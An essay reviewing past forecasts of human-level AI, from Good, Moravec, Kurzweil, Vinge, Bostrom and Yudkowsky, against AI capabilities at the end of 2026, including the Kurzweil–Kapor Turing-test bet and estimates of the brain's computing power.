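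Between 1988 and 1999, his date for a machine equal to a person moved about twelve years later, from about 2028 to 2040. His date for cheap hardware hardly moved, because computer prices fell faster than he had expected, which offset the increase in his estimate of how much computing the brain does.

Kurzweil's predictions have changed less. In 2005 he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince human judges in a typed conversation that it is a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as saying this would show "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans, by the end of the 2020s". He usually gives the year as 2029. He expects the transformation he calls the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all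 human intelligence was in 2005.

Bostrom outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist "within the first third of the next century", or by 2033. Many readers took this as a forecast. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. He also put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

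Yudkowsky's early range for the singularity was 2005 to 2020. His actual guess was about 2008 to 2015, which he widened at both ends until an arrival outside the range seemed unlikely to him. In an early 2001 mailing-list reply that appears to be his, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he kept 2020 as the outer limit and called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

Yudkowsky also published a target date, which readers can mistake for a forecast. Announcing a plan to build AI through open-source software, he wrote that the target was 2010, "assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE*). In the plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity*, he called 2005 preferable and explained that neither was the most likely date, but that he chose them as the probable deadline for finishing before other, more destructive technologies arrived. He later asked readers to treat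 anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

### What AI could do at the end of 2026

AI has surpassed people most in research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November after more than 160 years of human attempts. A LessWrong writer, djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, more than people had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

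In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Teams of agents can work on larger projects for longer. In November, Anthropic described how dozens of agents, working under one researcher, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Ordinary professional work is harder for AI systems. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The best system still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The index covers only work that can be done at a computer, and no robot comes near a person's all-round physical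 skill.

### Which dates were right?

| Prediction | Date | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence | "Perhaps" the 1980s | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: the singularity | 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater than human intelligence within thirty years | March 2023 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: machines equal to people | About 2028 | Open; met in part for reasoning |
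| Kurzweil: a machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; met in part, on shorter tests |
| Vinge: the same event as in 1993, at the latest | 2030 | Open; met in part in mathematics |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | 2033 | Open; he gave it less than 50 per cent |
| Moravec, 1999: a mobile machine with a human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Whether Vinge's date holds up depends on what he meant by "greater than human intelligence," and he died in 2024, so he can't clarify. Beating everyone at one demanding activity is too low a standard, since he was writing about minds that would take over from people in driving progress. Deep Blue met that low standard in 1997 by winning at chess, eight years before his window opened. If the phrase means surpassing people in every intellectual and creative dimension, as he wrote in 2010, then a system that fails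 most freelance projects clearly doesn't qualify. A middle reading, that AI must outdo the best people at some kinds of original research, was satisfied during 2026, which is inside his window.

Good's definition is less open to argument because it requires a machine to surpass every person at all intellectual activities. A machine fails it if a competent professional still does better at a single ordinary task. Bostrom's "practically every field" is only slightly looser, and he explicitly included social skills and general wisdom.

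Moravec's test was different because he wanted a machine with a body. In 1991 he pointed out that computers could play grandmaster chess while robots struggled to find and move the pieces, and he predicted that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in forty years. In mathematics, this has come true ahead of schedule. But the same paper expected household robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients by about 2010, and in 1999 he still expected person-sized robots to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by that year. The date passed without such robots. His 1999 article was more accurate about a smaller machine, a vacuum cleaner low enough to fit under furniture that returns to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Millions of homes now have one. His 2028 date looks good if the test is intellect, but he seems likely to miss it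 if the word "robots" in the opening sentence is taken seriously.

Yudkowsky's predicted range was wrong under any reasonable definition of human-level AI. In 2020, AI systems could write fluent text, but they could not do a programmer's daily work, let alone redesign themselves.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's 2029 date is unusual because he agreed in advance how to settle it. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

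Turing did not specify how long the interview should last or how skilled the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets a length but no standard of skill. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life histories. Nobody involved may have enhanced their intelligence with machines, which rules out a judge with an AI assistant.

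The computer must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking test is demanding. A computer exactly as humanlike as the people it competes with would have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top two out of four if there were no ties. Ties count in its favour, so its chance is somewhat higher, but it could still easily fail a single trial. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide.

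Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, senses and emotions, and that people learn much of what they know from experiences nobody has written down. A machine that learned by reading would lack this knowledge, and a careful judge would find the gaps. He thought a machine might get a perfect score on a school-leaving exam or win a television quiz, but he doubted that one could combine ideas in new and imaginative ways. Kurzweil replied that computing power and brain scanning were both improving exponentially, so engineers would be able to copy the brain's methods, including those behind emotion. He argued that the resulting machine would also have a computer's speed, memory and ability to share what it learns.

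Kapor and Kurzweil have each been partly right. As Kapor expected, machines won quizzes and passed exams long before they could do anything more original. But he underestimated what a machine could learn from text, and AI's mathematical work in 2026 makes it hard to maintain his doubt that machines could combine ideas in new ways. Kurzweil's date looks plausible, though engineers did not make this progress by copying the brain. Kapor's objection that a judge has two hours to probe for experiences the machine never had still stands.

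No machine has yet taken that test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of its judges in five-minute chats that it was human, and its makers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil posted a transcript of his conversation with it and found the chatbot lacking. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he did not claim the money and that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

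Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better short test in 2025. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, got 56 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. GPT-4o, without the persona, got 21 per cent, slightly less than the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

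Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would wrongly identify the machine at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 comfortably beat that standard, about 25 years late. The bet requires two-hour interviews, judges chosen by a committee in which a sceptic has a vote, and a machine that outranks real people as well as fooling the judges. ELIZA's score is another reason for caution, because a test in which almost a quarter of people choose a very simple program depends a lot on luck and first impressions.

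The bet was still open at the end of 2026. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about it, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. The median answer to a related question, about when an AI would first pass a long test with informed and adversarial judges, was May 2029. That is much closer to the 2030 deadline than an 85 per cent chance would suggest. But the two questions had different numbers of forecasters, and the judges in the bet need not be experts in detecting machines.

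### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often complain that such dates reveal more about the forecasters than about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined two versions of this complaint using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17 per cent would fall in that range by chance if the predictions were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, so the result gives the law very little support. It doesn't test the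 looser suspicion that people like to predict AI will arrive within their lifetimes.

Kelly's examples were also unreliable. One critic complained that his list gave Bostrom's prediction as 2004, though Bostrom had spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond. The critic also complained that the list used only the low end of Yudkowsky's range.

The other version is that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but far enough off that they won't be embarrassed if they are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts predict no better than non-experts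 and make the same kinds of mistake as the people whose predictions had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) misread the spreadsheet when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority", one of the possible answers for how the prediction was reached. An AI researcher who gave an argument had therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

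Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. "AGI researchers" are people working on artificial general intelligence rather than AI for particular tasks.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Among the groups, the people most committed to building general AI expect it soonest. Armstrong thought the cluster still appeared in every group except "everyone else", though he warned that the data were very sparse. We cannot tell from the figures whether optimists choose to work on general AI or become optimistic by working on it.

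Reducing predictions to single dates also distorts some of them. Armstrong took the midpoint of any range and rounded it down. This turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so his prediction looks like a miss even though the range is still open. Armstrong also treated dates for superintelligence or partial AI as dates for human-level AI, without adjusting them.

Most of the writers discussed here do not fit the pattern of AI always being twenty years away very well. Moravec was looking about forty years ahead in both 1988 and 1999, and Vinge's range ran from 12 to 37 years ahead. The pattern also requires a forecaster's date to move later as time passes. Moravec's did, but Kurzweil kept his date, which was 27 years away when he made the bet and 3 years away at the end of 2026, and Vinge kept the same range after seventeen years. Kurzweil and Vinge may turn out to be wrong, but their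 predictions can be checked because the dates stayed fixed.

Good followed the pattern more closely. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original sources for his 2016 review, found that Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. In 1962 Good named 1978, and by 1970 he had changed his estimate to "c. 1994 ± 10". Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, and the few people who published dates for human-level AI in those years extrapolated from computer power.

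Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the published dates because they came from so few kinds of people. In an edited version of the same collection, he counted 18 forecasts from the futurists of the 1990s, 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 23 from interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, but he gives the total as 65. The 29 is probably a misprint for 19, because he also writes that the first three groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection, which fits a total of 65. Either way, a cluster of dates in this collection could reflect the habits of a few overlapping circles of acquaintances.

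Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for doubt, which does not depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had that chance. They also distinguished "grind", where enough work and money will produce a result, from insight, where someone must have a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well. Moravec and Bostrom treated the arrival of AI largely as grind by tying it to the growth of computer power, which works only if no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, and a proof came fourteen years later.

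### How the sceptics did

The sceptics made fewer testable predictions than the futurists. Apart from Kapor, the best known of them gave no dates, so nobody can say whether they were too early or too late.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering questions in it. People outside receive perfect answers, but the man understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. His claim that such a machine would not have a mind is compatible with it doing everything a person does, so what AI can do in 2026 is not evidence for or against his argument.

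Armstrong and Sotala tried to derive a testable prediction from Searle's argument. People often talk about their own consciousness, and it's easier to seem conscious if you are, so someone who accepts the argument should expect a machine based on modified human brains to seem conscious sooner than one based on algorithms. This weaker prediction remains untested because no one has built the brain-based machine, though language models already talk about inner experience fluently enough to convince some users that they are conscious.

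The physicist Roger Penrose made a claim that could more easily be proved wrong. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he started from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. One such statement amounts to "these rules cannot prove this". Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, while a computer bound by the rules cannot prove it. He concluded that mathematical insight must involve something that no computer does, and he looked for it in undiscovered physics in the brain. He later contrasted his view with Searle's. Searle allowed that a computer could simulate what the brain does, while Penrose thought that even a computer's outward behaviour would eventually fall short.

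If so, the shortfall should appear in original mathematics, which is where AI has done best. A defender of Penrose can reply that no machine has been shown to recognise the truth of its own Gödel statement, and that these systems learned from proofs that human insight produced. The first reply is correct, but nobody has written down a human being's Gödel statement either, as Armstrong and Sotala pointed out about an earlier version of the argument. People also manage to reason despite being inconsistent, and a program on a real machine may be more like them than like a perfect logician. Accepting the second reply means accepting that a computer can go from old proofs to ones that had defeated every mathematician. Penrose's theorem-based argument may survive in some form, but his practical conclusion about what computers can do has fared badly.

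Vinge proposed another way to test Penrose's and Searle's views. If either was right, he expected hardware progress to stall in the early 2000s because chip design could not be automated. The period would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress". Computing power kept growing, but this is only weak evidence against Searle, who had no reason to think that designing a chip requires understanding.

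Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, did better. Muehlhauser was surprised to find that Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the explicit, hand-written rules of the 1960s. Many of those sentences are now false if taken literally, but Muehlhauser reads them in context and gives Dreyfus credit. Kurzweil's critics refused to make that kind of allowance for him.

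The most accurate doubters were little-known respondents to a 1972 survey, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years, or after 2022.

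## Did AI come from the machines and methods they expected?

Moravec was nearly right about the machines, but he and nearly all the other futurists were wrong about the methods. He calculated how much computing power a human mind needs and when that much would be cheap. By one way of counting, a graphics card now provides it at about the price he had in mind. He expected engineers to design the mind itself, but they instead trained large neural networks on human-written text.

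### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. His calculation has four steps:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second.
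2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 instructions a second, which is 10⁹, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The figure is for efficient programs that do the same work as large groups of neurons. It works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec accepted was probably too few to simulate a real one.

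Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he gave no independent reason for that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain has one megabyte for every MIPS, roughly the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history. That match is only suggestive, because both of the brain's numbers are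 guesses.

The fourth step is the least certain. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by counting neurons. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He recalled that this raised his estimate tenfold. Others got higher figures by counting signals.

| Estimate | Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
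| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching events in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons × connections × signals a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| De Garis, 2008 | Neurons × connections × signals a second | 10¹⁶ |

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, gave his estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a published exchange that opens with Hanson (1998). Sandberg doubted that the retina, a thin and highly standardised sheet, could represent the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex. He also objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small. That conclusion is backwards, since a smaller multiple would lower the figure.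 Moravec answered that evolution would maximise computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. He admitted that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

### What the money buys now

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030, with a machine's "brain" costing about $1,000 (about $2,000 in today's money). Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second at its peak. Shops have often charged more than the list price, and the card needs a computer around it, but by this count Moravec's hardware forecast came true about five years before his deadline.

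The count is generous because MIPS and graphics card ratings measure different things. MIPS measures instructions of all kinds, including comparing values, fetching data and jumping to another part of a program. Graphics cards are usually rated in floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts, and they reach their peak only by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. An ordinary 16-core processor running at five gigahertz, with each core completing four instructions per clock cycle, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of Moravec's target.

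Moravec knew from experience how misleading a computer's peak speed can be. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. Neural networks suit such hardware much better because they consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions on large blocks of numbers.

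In the 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen questioned Moravec's assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. He proposed adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop machine. Moravec granted that special hardware sometimes helps, and mentioned graphics chips, but he thought the advantage might not last. His forecast later came true through graphics chips.

Memory has lagged far behind Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS. The rule implies 100 terabytes, but the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

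Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns says that computing power doubles at an ever faster rate. The evidence in the 1990s seemed to support it. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reported that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS. Reaching 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2025 meant a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings in 28 years, which is one every 17 months. The doubling time is about 14 months if we count the crude four-bit arithmetic that many neural networks can run on, and more than two years for ordinary processors. Computing power kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking by any of these counts.

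Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse than Moravec's. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives it as 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in a $1,000 computer by 2023. The 2025 card falls short of that by a factor of about 200, or about 12 in four-bit arithmetic. Most of the difference between their results comes from their estimates of the brain's computing power. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of up to 20,000, so a forecast based on them cannot be more precise than about twenty years, at one doubling every 17 months.

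### Running a network and training one

Moravec's target is the speed needed to run an existing mind. Producing that mind takes far more computing. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 10²³ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Moravec's home computer, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 32 years for that, and GPT-3 fell far short of human ability. The review estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2025 used some 600 times as much as GPT-3 and would take the same home computer 19,000 years.

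Running the finished network takes much less computation. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly two operations with each to produce a fragment of a word. Moravec's machine could in principle produce almost 300 fragments a second, if it had enough memory to hold the network.

Moravec predicted part of this. He wrote that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would work through large sets of training examples, and that the makers would then copy the results into vast numbers of robots, each "born" fully educated. He was right about this arrangement and, for 2020, not far off about the scale, since a machine a thousand times as fast as his home computer could have trained GPT-3 in about twelve days.

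But he did not apply this reasoning to his own forecast. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. If an AI only has to be trained once and copying it costs almost nothing, the supercomputer can produce as many artificial workers as there are machines to run them. This is why AI companies came to spend far more than $20 million on training.

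### Does hardware set the pace?

Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He could be right about this even if his estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

His main evidence was that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, even though computers became vastly cheaper. Researchers' budgets for each machine fell as fast as prices did, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to about $10,000 in the late 1980s. Progress was slow in those years except in computer chess, where manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity. After 1990 the power available to researchers rose quickly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars over long distances.

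Hanson asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, most of the researchers shouldn't be fired and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would produce human-level AI in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others would bring that forward to year 19, and keeping only 125 would bring it forward to year 17. Keeping ten would bring it forward to year 14, but only if those ten could make every necessary discovery. Moravec doubted they could, because many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So even he thought that computing power was the tightest limit in the conditions of 1998, but not the only one.

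Hanson's other, better objection was that faster processors would not supply the knowledge that many AI programs seemed to lack. He said that speech, vision and chess had tracked computing power, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they knew progress there would depend on faster machines. They worked instead on problems where knowledge seemed to be what was missing. Moravec agreed that a machine would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and he hoped a large robot industry would gather it. The knowledge came instead from the enormous amount of writing people put on the internet. Neural networks could learn from it, and how much they learned depended heavily on computing power.

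Moravec was right that AI would advance as computing power did, but in recent years algorithms have improved almost as fast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power available for training grew 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, while better algorithms made each unit of computing three times as effective every year. Over five years, computing power grew by a factor of about 600 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 240.

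### The methods they expected

The systems of 2026 began as networks with random connection strengths. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts every connection slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the network attempts problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to answers that a person, another network or an automatic checker rated highly. Engineers choose the structure, the data and the rewards, but they don't program the abilities directly.

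Moravec had expected advanced AI to be closer to ordinary software. In 1998 he wrote that learning would matter more as programs grew, but he also argued that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for robots. A fast processor, he said, doesn't have to rely on masses of slow components as the brain does. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a rare interview he gave that April, reports that he had imagined advanced AI as a set of custom modules, each coding for particular abilities. He had thought neural networks imitated something their makers didn't understand, and ChatGPT surprised him.

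Moravec could have learned about the right method from a colleague. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton for a magazine's Winter 1984 issue, recalls him arguing that intelligence would come from patterns of connection between many simple units working at once, not from the formal manipulation of symbols. The right general method was in print before *Engines of Creation* or *Mind Children*. Good had come close in 1965, when he predicted neural circuitry.

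Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods from scans. They did not need a scan of a working brain, and took only a rough idea from biology, simple units with adjustable connections, which dates from the 1940s. Some of Moravec's and Kurzweil's admirers say the prediction more or less came true, since language models have human-like biases and are bad at some of the same things as people. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the models learn from human writing.

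De Garis described the most elaborate route. Molecule-sized robots would explore the brain, neuroscientists would use the findings to explain intelligence, and engineers would build the result with genetic algorithms and an artificial version of the way embryos grow. The finished machines would be quantum computers. In 2008 he noted that the largest supercomputers were already close to his estimate of the brain's speed but were "far from being intelligent by human standards", and he concluded that neuroscience was the missing ingredient. His own project in Xiamen planned an artificial brain of 15,000 neural network modules. These were the right components, but he meant to evolve them, which is a slow way to tune a large network. A genetic algorithm uses only each complete variant's score, whereas the method engineers now use calculates a useful adjustment for every connection at once.

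De Garis also predicted that computers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, so that a handheld object would hold a trillion trillion bits, or 125 billion terabytes. Portable drives in 2026 hold a few terabytes, so his figure was too high by a factor of more than ten billion. He presented it as an extrapolation of Moore's law, but at the rate he quoted, one doubling every year or two, storage would reach that level in 2048 at the earliest. The best handheld devices of 2008 held about a trillion bits, and a trillion trillion is 40 doublings more. He seems to have worked out when the parts of a flat chip would shrink to the size of atoms, and then assumed that every atom in a solid object would store data.

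Several of these writers expected nanotechnology to help create advanced AI, and some thought it would threaten everyone. In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted a "nanowar" before 2015, but nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machines that Drexler described.

The code that defines a modern network can be short, as Yudkowsky expected of his seed AI, but the network's abilities lie in billions of learned numbers. No person or machine can yet edit those numbers the way a programmer edits code, and finding the right ones takes warehouses full of chips. In 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that general methods had spread from one field to another with less adjustment for each field than he had allowed for. His examples were AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat the best human Go players, and the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

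### Can the brain tell us when AI will arrive?

Yudkowsky still holds his main objection to Moravec, which is to using the brain to forecast AI at all. In an imaginary conversation with Moravec set in 1988, he argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first and nothing for the other two. The brain is evidence of how much computing evolution needed, but engineers could need less or more depending on how good their ideas are.

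Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting AI by comparing their computation looks reasonable only because we know less about it.

Later chess programs support him. Moravec used Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. By 2009, a chess program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The speed Moravec relied on described the chess programs of 1997 and soon went out of date.

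Moravec forecast the hardware for AI by 2010, not AI itself, so his defenders are right that Yudkowsky attacks a prediction Moravec never made. The hardware arrived early. In 2004, Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, the speed he had specified in 1988. Later accounts, including Yudkowsky's, give 2008 as the year computers reached that speed.

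Moravec reportedly also argued that the software would follow the hardware. Evolution had found intelligence blindly, in what he guessed was no more than 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", so engineers who can see what they are doing should find it with a feasible amount of trial and error. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) calls his hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and asks why almost everyone doubted that computing power would turn into intelligence. Gwern had once thought the idea sounded like numerology.

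A later forecast gives a fairer test of the method than Moravec's does. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made five guesses, most of them based on biology, at the computing needed to train a human-level AI. One guess counted the computation done by the brains of every animal that ever lived. She combined the five and estimated that someone would first be able to afford that much computing in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent. A later version of the model, with corrected figures, gives a date of 2030.

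Yudkowsky can say he warned about exactly this. Nobody could graph the growth of knowledge, and misjudging it moved the forecast by more than twenty years. But he also expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations irrelevant, and that had not happened by 2026. Progress has been regular enough that changing a few numbers repairs the forecast, so his claim that these estimates are worthless looks too strong. They placed AI within decades when many experts expected it to take centuries, though they were not precise enough to identify the decade.

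### The rising water

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would catch up with people. He imagined human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain tops. Our ancestors needed to see, move and deal with one another for millions of years, so evolution made us superb at these things, and we don't notice the effort they take. Nobody's survival depended on algebra, so we are bad at it and a modest machine can overtake us. This contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is now called Moravec's paradox.

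When Hans Moravec wrote in 1998, computers had just begun to match people at harder intellectual work, such as proving theorems. In 1996, a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec expected computers to match even people's strongest abilities within another half century, or by about 2048.

| Ability | Place in the landscape | At the end of 2026 |
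|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, rote memorisation | Lowlands | Flooded before he wrote |
| Chess | Foothills | Flooded in 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothills | Flooded in 2026, up to famous open problems |
| Social interaction | Peak | Partly flooded, in short typed conversations |
| Movement | Peak | Largely flooded for running and acrobatics |
| Hand-eye coordination | Peak | Dry |

Moravec was right about the broad pattern. AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. His map did not include programming, but it fits his reasoning, because people have programmed for less than a century and AI agents are already good at it.

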